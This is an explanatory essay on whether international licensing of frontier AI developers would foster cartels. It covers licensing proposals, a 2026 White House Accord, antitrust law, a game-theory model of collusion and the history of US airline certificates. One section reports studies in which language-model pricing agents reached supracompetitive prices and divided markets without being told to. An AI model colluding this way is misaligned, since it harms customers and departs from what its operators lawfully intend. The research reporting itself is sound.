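# Cartels and barriers to entry among internationally licensed AI developers

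## What an international licence for AI developers would do, and what a cartel is

An international licence for AI developers, issued under rules agreed by states, would allow its holder, the licensee, to build AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. Systems at that level are called frontier systems, and the companies or state bodies that build them are called frontier developers. Developers without a licence, at least in the participating states, would have to stay below the frontier. No such licence existed in December 2026. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several licensing schemes, mostly because they fear that a stolen or carelessly handled frontier system could do harm far outside the country that built it.

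A competition lawyer would worry that the same schemes help cartels, which are agreements among rival sellers to limit competition with one another. A licence can cut the number of firms that may sell a product, and common rules give those firms reasons to meet. How much this helps a cartel depends on who grants the licence, what triggers the need for one, and above all whether the number of holders is limited.

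### Three proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the firms to national regulators. The organisation would check that a state had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. The state's regulator would then issue three kinds of licence: one for each model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), with 10²⁴ as the example figure; one for firms that train such models; and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data-centre licence would make the other two enforceable, because its holder could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm.

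States would have a commercial reason to join. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. The idea comes partly from aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the US regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The licensing regime would set minimum standards without limiting the number of developers, so any firm in a certified state that met the conditions would get a licence.

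In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described four institutions that could develop one after another. The first is domestic rules, which apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations and might in time require a regulator's approval before a run begins. The second is an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect firms and data centres directly. The third is a chip agreement, whose members would withhold the best chips from any state that the agency had not found compliant. These first three are standards too, though with stronger penalties for states that do not meet them. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely than one that included China.

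The fourth institution, Belfield's "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", would pool public and private money and consolidate frontier training at one cluster. A late phase of the plan would merge the remaining projects into it. This is the only part of the three proposals that limits the number of developers, and it would leave only one project, at least among the United States and its allies. Belfield named Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the possible partners, and these are most of the firms that would otherwise compete.

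*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a simpler scheme in which governments would turn their AI safety institutes into independent national regulators. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second. A firm that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if the product adds no significant capability. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders in the criminal courts. It could not license an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, because the scheme bans such systems. The scheme does not cap the number of developers. It also has no international licensing body, so states would have to agree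 to copy one another's rules.

The thresholds determine which developers need a licence. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Trager and colleagues' example threshold would cover a model trained with a twentieth of that, ControlAI's would cover GPT-4 itself, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt it. ControlAI's compute threshold, which corresponds to a data centre with roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, is lower still in practice, because a data centre of that size would need more than three years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold covers more firms every year as computing gets cheaper. One that rises with the frontier, as Belfield intends, continues to cover only a handful of large companies and leaves smaller ones free to compete below it.

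### Who could hold a licence in December 2026

The obvious candidates are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon is also a candidate, both as a developer of its own models and as a seller of computing power. Candidates outside the United States include Mistral in Paris and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which develop open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models by some months.

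That makes about ten companies, the top of the five-to-ten range that Belfield expected governance to focus on. Microsoft and Nvidia also matter because Microsoft runs data centres where others train models and Nvidia makes most of the chips, so rules on computing power would affect them whatever models they build themselves.

This list depends heavily on the choice of scheme. Chinese developers could hold licences under Trager and colleagues' plan if China sought certification, but not under an agency of US allies. Trager and colleagues would also have regulators require security measures against unauthorised copying of weights, and a regulator might read that requirement as ruling out open release altogether. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any data centre can sell access to it, and nobody controls the price. If open release were ruled out, the licensees would therefore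 lose their cheapest competition without any agreement among themselves.

### The White House Accord

The closest thing to such a regime at the end of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" was the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

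The companies later set deadlines with the administration's AI task force, agreeing on December 3 to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to hold the first board review by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

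The Accord is not a licence, because nobody needs permission under it to train a model and no threshold triggers its duties. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Both remained as free to build AI as before. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. It is also purely American. The US delegation had advocated "the rejection of global governance" at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

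Two features would nonetheless interest a competition lawyer. The signatories, who are rivals or one another's suppliers, agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the text. If a later law adopted terms written by the firms it regulates, it would carry an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve those firms.

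### What a cartel does, and what protects it

Cartels usually fix prices, restrict output or divide markets. AI developers might fix prices by agreeing on a minimum charge per million tokens, the word fragments by which they bill customers. They might restrict output by agreeing on a ceiling for the computing power they offer for sale. They might divide the market by territory, customer or field of use, with one developer serving banks, for example, and another serving drug discovery.

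Suppose that customers would buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and that each unit costs $20 to supply. Competition pushes the price down towards $20, at which customers buy 80 units. Sellers who act as one will instead charge $60, the price that maximises their joint profit of (P − 20)(100 − P). They sell 40 units and share a profit of $1,600, while customers are worse off by $2,400. Nobody receives the other $800, which is the value, above cost, of the 40 units that customers no longer buy.

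The members could get the same result by agreeing to sell 40 units and letting the market set the price, which is why the law treats a quota much like a fixed price. Dividing the market can also have this effect, without any agreement on price or quantity, because each seller then has a monopoly in its own share of the market.

If a cartel charges $60 for something that costs $20 to supply, an outsider could profit by charging $50, so the cartel needs a barrier to entry to last. Here the term means a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than established firms. Economists have argued for decades over what counts as a barrier. Joe Bain included anything that lets established firms keep prices above cost without attracting newcomers, which scale alone can do. George Stigler included only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. The difference matters for AI because Belfield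 projected that, on past trends, a frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. By Stigler's definition that cost is not in itself a barrier, since established developers must pay it too. But they can pay it from revenue, while a newcomer has to find investors.

A licence adds an obstacle that money alone may not overcome. Belfield expected compliance to cost only a small fraction of what development costs. That seems right for tests and paperwork, which a company that can afford the chips can also afford. But Trager and colleagues would make a firm's licence depend partly on documenting its past compliance with the rules on development and deployment. A new developer has none of the records that an established one has built up over years, so unless the rule makes allowance for this, it works as a barrier to entry, even if its drafters didn't intend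 that. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argued for a US licence but still warned that overbroad restrictions could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

### The basic law

In the United States the central provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the section would ban nearly every contract, because a firm that promises its goods to one buyer can no longer sell them to another. So in the *Standard Oil* case of 1911 the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Courts now decide what is unreasonable in two main ways.

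Courts apply the per se rule to agreements they regard as so reliably harmful that they will hear no justification. Price fixing between competitors is the standard example, and agreements between them to restrict output or divide markets normally fall under the rule too. A prosecutor has to prove that the agreement existed but not that anyone overpaid, and the defendants cannot argue that their price was fair. Individuals risk up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

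Courts judge most other agreements, including joint ventures and much technical standard-setting, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. If that doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

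Safety is hard to use as a defence under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider this argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition is itself bad. Developers who agreed to hold back a product because competition was making them reckless would be relying on a similar argument.

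European Union competition law is based on Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Price fixing and market sharing are restrictions by object, so the European Commission need not prove that they had any effect. This much resembles the American rule, but Article 101 also contains an exception that is open in principle to any agreement. The parties must show that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction in it is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A safety agreement might be easier to defend under this exception than under section 1, though a cartel would hardly ever qualify.

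Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position, whether held by one firm or by several together, and unfairly high prices can count as an abuse. American law has no real equivalent. A firm that acquired its monopoly lawfully may charge what it likes, and section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. Five licensees that watched each other's price lists and kept their own prices high, without ever communicating, would not violate section 1.

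### Two worries that pull against each other

A closed club is a set of licensees that outsiders cannot join, or can join only with the members' consent. Customers cannot buy from anyone else, and members can raise prices or let quality fall without attracting a new competitor. The usual remedy in competition policy is to admit more firms and keep them from discussing business with one another.

Many supporters of licensing fear that more competition would make AI development more dangerous. Trager and colleagues wrote that competition among firms and among states can push them to take greater risks with the technology. Belfield made the same point about companies, which have to satisfy shareholders, have limited cash, and do not bear the full cost of an accident that harms other people. On this view, each additional licensee adds to the pressure to take risks. However, fewer competitors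 do not make development safer in every formal model of such a race.

Both worries apply to a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow or pause capability gains together. Suppose five licensees agree to hold back their next models for six months. They gain time for testing, but they also avoid six months of competition with one another. Each can keep selling its old model at the old price, and a customer who wants the better model has no one to buy it from. A court would have grounds to call this either a safety measure or a restriction of output. In 2026 this uncertainty led to a dispute over whether developers should be exempt from antitrust law.

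## Testing whether the licensees could hold a cartel together

Every member of a cartel has a reason to break it. In the earlier example, where a service costs $20 to supply and the cartel charges $60, a member that secretly offered $59 could take all the customers and earn $1,599 alone, instead of a share of $1,600. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated this temptation as the central problem of collusion. He assumed that rivals want to collude, and argued that their success depends on how well they can detect secret price cuts. A member that cheats will deny it or disguise the discount as better service, so the others usually have to infer it from the customers they lose.

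Stigler wrote little about new firms entering the market. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed the research since Stigler and listed three problems that a cartel faces from the start: coordination, cheating and entry. Members have to both detect and punish cheating, so they have four tasks in all, and a licence would affect each of them.

### How a licence would help a cartel

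Cartel members must agree on a price and on how much each will sell before they can enforce anything. That takes meetings, which are risky when the purpose is illegal. Yet Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that all 81 of the convicted international cartels they studied had met face to face. Licensees would have lawful reasons to meet, as the signatories of the White House Accord already do. Cooperation can also outlast the law that encouraged it. Between 1933 and 1935, the US National Industrial Recovery Act let industries write roughly 700 codes of fair competition, which in effect exempted them from antitrust law. Steel producers went on cooperating after the Supreme Court struck the act down, according to research that Levenstein and Suslow cite in their survey.

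Cheating would also become easier to detect. Stigler thought the ideal method was to fix each member's share of the market and inspect its output, because a member that cannot sell more gains nothing from a lower price. He made an exception for services, whose output is hard to inspect. AI is a service, but it runs on machines that an inspector can count. If licensees had to report their computing power and the regulator published figures for each firm, every member could see roughly who was expanding. Computing power would be an imperfect measure of output, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers, and a more efficient model serves more customers per chip. But European cartonboard makers ran a cartel with less information. They sent reports on their orders, production, sales and capacity to a Swiss firm called Fides, which gave them back only the combined totals.

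Even without such reports, licensees could probably police their public price lists. Suppose, as Stigler did, that rivals have a 1% chance of learning about each secret discount. A seller that gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is nearly certain. A special price for one bank or one drug company is much easier to hide. So individual subscribers and small software firms would probably pay the cartel's price, while the largest private customers could still bargain. Governments are an exception among large buyers because they often publish the bids they receive.

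A private cartel often has no way to punish a cheat except a price war, which hurts every member. A licensing body could impose fines or withdraw a licence. It would be unlikely to punish a licensee openly for charging too little, but a safety rule could have the same effect. A cap on the computing power each licensee may run, for example, would also limit how much each could sell, so the state would be enforcing a cartel's quotas, perhaps without meaning to. Some historians think the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of American railways, played a similar role by holding together the collusion that the railways had repeatedly failed to sustain by themselves.

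A licence would help a cartel most by keeping new competitors out. American salt producers formed the country's first known price-fixing cartel in the nineteenth century and tried many times to make one last, sometimes with help from state regulators. Each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because the barriers to entry were too low. A closed group of licensees would have the barrier the salt producers lacked, and the state would maintain it at public expense.

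### The condition for collusion

A standard game theory model shows how much the barrier matters. Suppose that *n* equal licensees share a monopoly profit of 1 unit a year, so each gets 1/*n*. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due in a year. A *d* of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%.

A member that keeps to the agreement earns 1/*n* this year, *d*/*n* in today's money next year, *d*²/*n* the year after, and so on. These sums add up to 1/(*n*(1 − *d*)). A member that cheats undercuts the others slightly, takes the whole market and earns 1 this year. It earns nothing afterwards, because the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good. Keeping to the agreement is worth more, or at least as much, when

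1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) ≥ 1, which is the same as *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two licensees can collude if *d* is at least 0.5, five if it is at least 0.8, and twenty if it is at least 0.95. Twenty seems implausibly many, and one reason the model allows it is that no new firms ever enter the market.

If there is a chance *h* each year that an entrant arrives and ends the cartel, a member discounts next year's profit by a factor of *d*(1 − *h*) instead of *d*. For *n* licensees to collude, this factor must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. With *d* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.2, it is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough for four licensees, who need 0.75, but not for five, who need 0.80. If the licensing law closes entry, *h* falls to zero, the factor rises to 0.95, and five licensees can collude too.

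The 20% is only an illustration, but the same arithmetic gives the yearly chance of entry at which a cartel of any size would break up. The threshold is 47% for two licensees, about 16% for five, and about 5% for ten, which is roughly the number of plausible candidates in December 2026. A regime that issues very few licences would therefore need very open entry to prevent collusion, but a regulator that wants few developers will usually not want new ones.

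### Why a pacing agreement is harder to keep

In a price cartel, the reward for cheating ends when the others match the lower price. They can do that within days of finding out, so the full year of profit assumed in the cartel model already overstates the gain from cheating. A developer that breaks a pacing agreement by secretly training a better AI model and releasing it keeps the market until its rivals catch up, which takes longer than matching a price.

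Call this extra prize *L* and measure it in years of monopoly profit, valued today. The cheat now earns 1 + *L*, so the agreement holds only if

1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) ≥ 1 + *L*.

For five licensees with closed entry and *d* = 0.95, the left side is 1/(5 × 0.05) = 4, so the licensees keep to the agreement as long as *L* is no more than 3. If they expect a secret lead to be worth more than three years of monopoly profit, their pacing agreement breaks down, although the same five firms could still fix prices.

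| Licensees | Discount factor needed | Highest yearly chance of entry they can withstand (*d* = 0.95) | Largest prize *L* they can resist (*d* = 0.95, entry closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | about 47% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.75 | about 21% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | about 16% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | about 5% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | none | 0 |

The actual size of *L* is disputed. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that open models regularly match what the frontier could do six months earlier. If a lead lasts only that long, *L* is about half a year, and even ten licensees could resist breaking the agreement. But a developer might expect its lead to grow, because a better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. It might then put *L* at ten years or more, or even treat it as unlimited. One licensee that believes its lead will compound is enough to break the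 agreement, whether or not it is right.

Reports on computing power would help with this problem too, by exposing a large training run before it finishes, but they would not expose a better training method that needs no extra chips. The members would also have difficulty defining what they had agreed to. Stigler observed that firms find it harder to collude when they have no clear best policy to agree on, and he gave the direction of research as his example. Everyone can check a price, but developers could argue for months about whether a new model counts as a capability gain.

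### What the model leaves out

The condition assumes equal firms, identical products and perfect detection of cheating. It also assumes that a cheating firm can serve the whole market at once, which a developer short of chips could not do. A chip shortage makes cheating less profitable, but it also weakens retaliation, because the other firms cannot greatly increase their output either.

Without the assumption that licensees are equal, one with a share *s* of the cartel's profit will keep to a price agreement if *s*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1. With entry closed and *d* at 0.95, any member with less than 5% of the profit does better by cheating, however few members there are. With the 20% chance of entry, that threshold rises to 24%. Small licensees are therefore the most likely to cheat, and a large licensee that wanted to keep the cartel together might have to give them more than their share.

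If the products differ, a price cut wins fewer customers, so a member gains less by cheating. However, the members then have to agree on a set of prices instead of one, and punishment is weaker because retaliatory price cuts also win fewer customers from the cheater. Which effect is larger differs between economists' models.

Imperfect detection does more damage to a cartel. When a licensee's sales drop, it may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers have simply bought less. In a well-known theory, members respond to any unexplained drop with a temporary price war, because otherwise everybody would cheat and blame the market. Prices then swing even though nobody has cheated. Better information makes these wars unnecessary, so a regulator that publishes detailed figures for each firm could end up stabilising a cartel.

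Firms also differ in patience. A firm that may not survive the year gives little weight to future cartel profits, so its *d* in the model is low. In their 2010 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when a member's income did not cover its interest payments. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier developers were still making large losses in early 2026, though mostly because they were spending heavily on growth. An investor-funded firm with years of cash in hand may still be quite patient.

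### How long real cartels last

Some cartels collapse quickly, as economists once expected most to do, but the average life across the studies in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported, had the longest average. The 81 international cartels in the later study, which American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, lasted a mean of 8.1 years and a median of 7. Brazilian cartels seem to have been shorter-lived. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* reports that the 120 cartels the country's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022 lasted four years on average, and that about a fifth lasted less than three months.

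Nearly all of these figures come from cartels that were caught or left good records, so they may not be typical. Both of Levenstein and Suslow's papers also exclude state-run cartels, on the grounds that states have aims besides profit. A licensing regime would fall between the private cartels they studied and the state-run ones they excluded.

Why the cartels ended matters more for a licensing regime than how long they lasted. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, and the risk of a cartel breaking up rose sharply after 1995, when the authorities began to pursue international cartels in earnest. Some were already failing when a member confessed in return for amnesty, so the figure slightly overstates the effect of enforcement. Even so, a regime that gave licensees broad antitrust immunity would remove the most common reason these cartels ended.

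In the nineteen industries for which the 2006 survey used detailed case studies, entry caused just over a third of cartel breakdowns, more than any other factor. Disputes over how to share the gains caused about a quarter, and cheating less than a tenth. Entry can also end a cartel quickly, as it did in the vitamin B6 market, where Chinese producers' share rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993 and the cartel gave up the following year. An AI licence that kept out Chinese developers would prevent this kind of entry.

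The evidence on cheating suggests that successful cartels do not rely much on the punishments in the model. A third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme, under which a member that sold more than its quota typically bought goods from those that had sold less. Cartels with such a scheme were less likely to collapse on their own, while those that carried out punishments against members were more likely to do so.

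The number of members, which ranged from 2 to 35, made no measurable difference to how long a cartel lasted. This finding is harder to reconcile with the theory. The reason may be that the study includes only cartels that managed to form, and a large group that forms one has presumably found some way to stay organised, which was often a trade association. Still, the exact line between four licensees and five deserves little weight, because a common licensing body could keep ten firms organised, as trade associations did for large cartels.

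AI changes rapidly, and rapid change has made cartels harder to sustain in other industries. One study in the survey found collusion most likely in markets that grew moderately, since very fast growth brings uncertainty and attracts newcomers. Another found that cartels broke up sooner when demand was unpredictable. Licensees whose best products changed every few months would have to keep renegotiating prices and market shares, and each renegotiation could lead to a dispute.

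### Would newcomers come without a licence?

The harm from a closed group of licensees would depend on how many developers would otherwise enter the market. If AI were heading for monopoly anyway, a cap on licences would change little.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Training a leading model is expensive but running it is cheap, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. They added that data, computing power and talent are scarce, and that early leaders have an advantage. However, they expected strong competition among less capable models, where open models were already multiplying.

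Goldstein and Salib accept the description of costs but reject the conclusion. They argue that the training cost should be judged against the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. A market that size can support several such investments. Customers also prefer different models, and some will pay for more than one. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems with checkable answers, so a firm with many users gains less from their data than it once did.

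Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument concerns firms close behind the leaders. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for a little over $5 million. Both figures leave out research, as critics have pointed out about V3's, but others can now reuse what DeepSeek learned. More generally, Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better techniques halve the cost of training a model to a given level of capability every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match after two years.

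The evidence so far favors Goldstein and Salib on AI models. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier, and several new companies have reached it. Goldstein and Salib's argument does not cover chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated, and it would be weaker if training costs began to grow faster than revenue.

But it describes a market without licences, where competition comes largely from followers, many of which publish their models' weights. A licensing regime could stop these firms. Whether it did would depend largely on the threshold for needing a licence. If better techniques halve the number of operations needed every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years later. It would then need no training licence even under ControlAI's rule, and licensees could charge monopoly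 prices only for what their newest models do better. If the regime instead defined the frontier by capability, that limit on their prices would disappear. In the model, the licence itself would have reduced *h* from a high figure to almost zero.

### Collusion without an agreement

Licensees may not need to talk to one another to keep prices high. Sellers increasingly let software set their prices, and it can learn to do this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Their programs set prices against each other round after round and learned to charge more than the competitive price.

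Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the test with language models as the sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers also found that concern about starting a price war partly explained the models' pricing. The same fear of retaliation holds the cartel together in the model above.

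Language models can divide markets too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several products to sell, and each product's price depended on its total supply. The models ended up splitting the products between them instead of competing in all of them.

These were simulated markets, and real developers negotiate their largest contracts through people. The results are more worrying for published prices. A handful of licensees would compete with the same few rivals every day, with no new entrants to disrupt their pricing, and they would presumably use their own models to set prices. High prices that arose this way would fall outside section 1 of the Sherman Act.

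## Recognising a licence that shuts out newcomers: US airlines from 1938 to 1978

From 1938 to 1978, a US airline needed a federal certificate to fly scheduled services between states. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which issued the certificates from 1940, never gave one to a new company that wanted to join the established national airlines. This licensing system brought *h*, the yearly chance of entry in the model of collusion, close to zero. The law set no limit on the number of airlines and listed competition among the Board's aims, but the test for a certificate and the way the Board applied it closed the industry to newcomers.

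### What the 1938 Act required

The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) treated existing U.S. airlines and new ones very differently. An existing airline had to apply within 120 days and show that it had flown its routes continuously since May 14, 1938. Unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient, the regulator had to certify it "upon proof of such fact only". Twenty-three firms applied this way, and the regulator turned down three: two small airlines with weak finances and interrupted service, and a freight company that had no airline of its own. Sixteen of the successful applicants became known as the trunk airlines, which flew the main routes between large cities.

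A new airline had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide a service and that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The Act provided that the application "shall be denied" unless the regulator found that the service was required. This second test depended on the market, so a safe and solvent airline could fail it because others already flew the route.

The Act also regulated prices. Each airline had to publish its fares and could charge neither more nor less than the published amount. This made the secret discounts that Stigler wrote about illegal. The Board had to approve fares too, and airlines that shared a route generally ended up charging the same, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors. (On international routes the Board approved fares that the airlines had agreed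 among themselves.)

The AI licensing plans of Trager and colleagues and of ControlAI contain only tests of fitness. They would start to resemble the 1938 Act if a legislature gave today's frontier developers licences automatically and required later applicants to show that the world needed another developer.

### How an application failed

A new company that wanted to fly between Chicago and Kansas City in the 1950s had to file an application and notify the interested parties, including the airlines already on the route. Any of them could file a protest, and the Board then held a public hearing.

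At the hearing the company carried the burden of proof on both questions. It could show its fitness with its own accounts, aircraft and staff. Need was harder to prove, because the best evidence would have been passengers who were not yet flying. The incumbents could reply that they had empty seats, or that they would add flights if demand grew, which the Act let them do without asking the Board. A promise of lower fares might not help much either. Kaplan and Graham, two economists on the Board's staff, wrote in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that the Board often did not even try to find out which airline could serve a route at the lowest cost.

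Other applicants made the case longer, because the Board had to hear rival applications for the same route together and sometimes combined the routes of a whole region in one proceeding. The Second Circuit considered one of these proceedings, the Great Lakes-Southeast case, in *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959), where the city of Nashville objected to how the Board had drawn the region's boundaries.

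A company that got through the hearing could still wait years for an answer. The D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952) concerned some of the "irregular" carriers, small airlines that had started flying after the war under an exemption from the certificate rule. They had applied for permission to continue, and an examiner had finished the hearings, but the Board had not issued a decision. Meanwhile, it adopted a regulation limiting how much they could fly. Such an applicant has no refusal to appeal, and its business shrinks while it waits.

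Incumbents could challenge a favourable decision in court. In 1956 certificated airlines and several railways challenged an order on the irregular carriers, which Judge Prettyman, in *American Airlines, Inc*, called "the latest in a long series". Even established airlines could spend years trying to win one route. Southern Airways won an extension from Memphis to Florida in 1969. A court cancelled the award after Delta, a rival applicant, objected, and the Board held new hearings and decided again in February 1973. The case then returned to court, where Judge Wilkey (1974) wrote an opinion on it. Unlike a new company, Southern already had a certificate and income from other routes.

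The Ford White House's draft bill, the *Aviation Act of 1975* (1975), would have given the Board ten months to decide an ordinary domestic application and twelve to decide a major one, with thirty extra days in extraordinary circumstances. If the Board missed the deadline, the applicant would have received the certificate it had asked for, so incumbents would have had much less to gain from dragging out a case.

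### How many newcomers the Board admitted

More than 75 airlines from outside the trunk group applied for trunk routes after 1950, and the Board approved none of them, according to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, an enthusiasts' history. That count probably overstates how closed the routes were, because the Board did let some smaller airlines onto them, partly to reduce the subsidies it paid those airlines. But even Rasenberger (1975), a lawyer who defended the Board while arguing for the smaller airlines, conceded in *Deregulation and Local Airline Service* that it had not made a practice of certifying new trunk airlines. The only important exception he could find was an airline that flew to Puerto Rico.

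Mergers reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to ten. United absorbed Capital, Delta took over Chicago and Southern and later Northeast, and three others disappeared in the same way. The Board preferred to let a weak airline merge with a stronger one rather than let it fail. Because no new trunk airlines replaced those that disappeared, each merger permanently reduced the number of competitors.

Rasenberger answered that the Board had admitted over fifty airlines of other kinds since 1938, including more than twenty local airlines, eight cargo airlines, five helicopter airlines and twenty-five of the irregular carriers. One of the local airlines, Allegheny, had become the sixth largest airline in the country by number of passengers, but most of the new airlines had permission to serve only towns or types of traffic that the trunk airlines did not want. A regulator can therefore report many new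 licences while the most profitable part of the market stays closed. An AI regulator could do this by licensing many small specialised developers but no new frontier developers.

### Fares that the Board did not control

The Board had no power over an airline that flew only within one state. This let Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas fly large jets between big cities at their own fares. As Judge Wilkey (1978) explained in *California v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, the Board did set fares for its own certificated airlines on routes inside those states. On some routes, passengers could therefore choose between a regulated fare and a much lower one.

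Senator Edward Kennedy compared the two in *Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977), the transcript of his debate with airline executives and a former chairman of the Board. He was sponsoring a bill to loosen the Board's control at the time.

| Intrastate flight | Fare | Regulated flight | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to San Francisco, 456 miles | $32 | Boston to Washington, 399 miles | $56 |
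| Dallas to San Antonio | $15 to $25 | Dallas to San Antonio | $41 |
| Miami to Orlando | $18 | Miami to Orlando | $36 |
| | | Boston to New York, about as far as Miami to Orlando | $37 |

The California flight cost 7 cents a mile and the Boston to Washington flight cost 14 cents. The Dallas comparison is better evidence, because distance and weather were the same for both airlines. Lamar Muse, the head of Southwest, said its fares were about 40% below the Board's during weekday working hours and another 40% below that at other times. Those discounts match the $25 and $15 fares in Kennedy's figures.

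The executives on the panel disputed the comparison, though not the fares themselves. Albert Casey of American Airlines said that his airline served food and had to run a national network, though he put the cost of the food at only about $4 a passenger. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny said that Texas had cheap labour, and Muse replied that Southwest paid new first officers $800 a month, while Allegheny paid $750. Kennedy added that the intrastate airlines dealt with the same national unions.

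Much of the difference came from how many people were on each plane. By Kennedy's figures, PSA put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, or about 95. American put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55%, or about 67. If the two flights cost the same to operate, PSA's cost per passenger would be 30% lower for this reason alone. Southwest also used its gates more heavily, handling 26,000 passengers a month through one gate in San Antonio, where its rival Braniff used four gates for 27,000.

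A more serious objection is that California also regulated PSA's fares, so the comparison there is partly between two regulators. The intrastate airlines also began on unusually busy routes. Muse replied that Southwest had since entered the Rio Grande Valley, a much smaller market, and traffic there had risen from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976.

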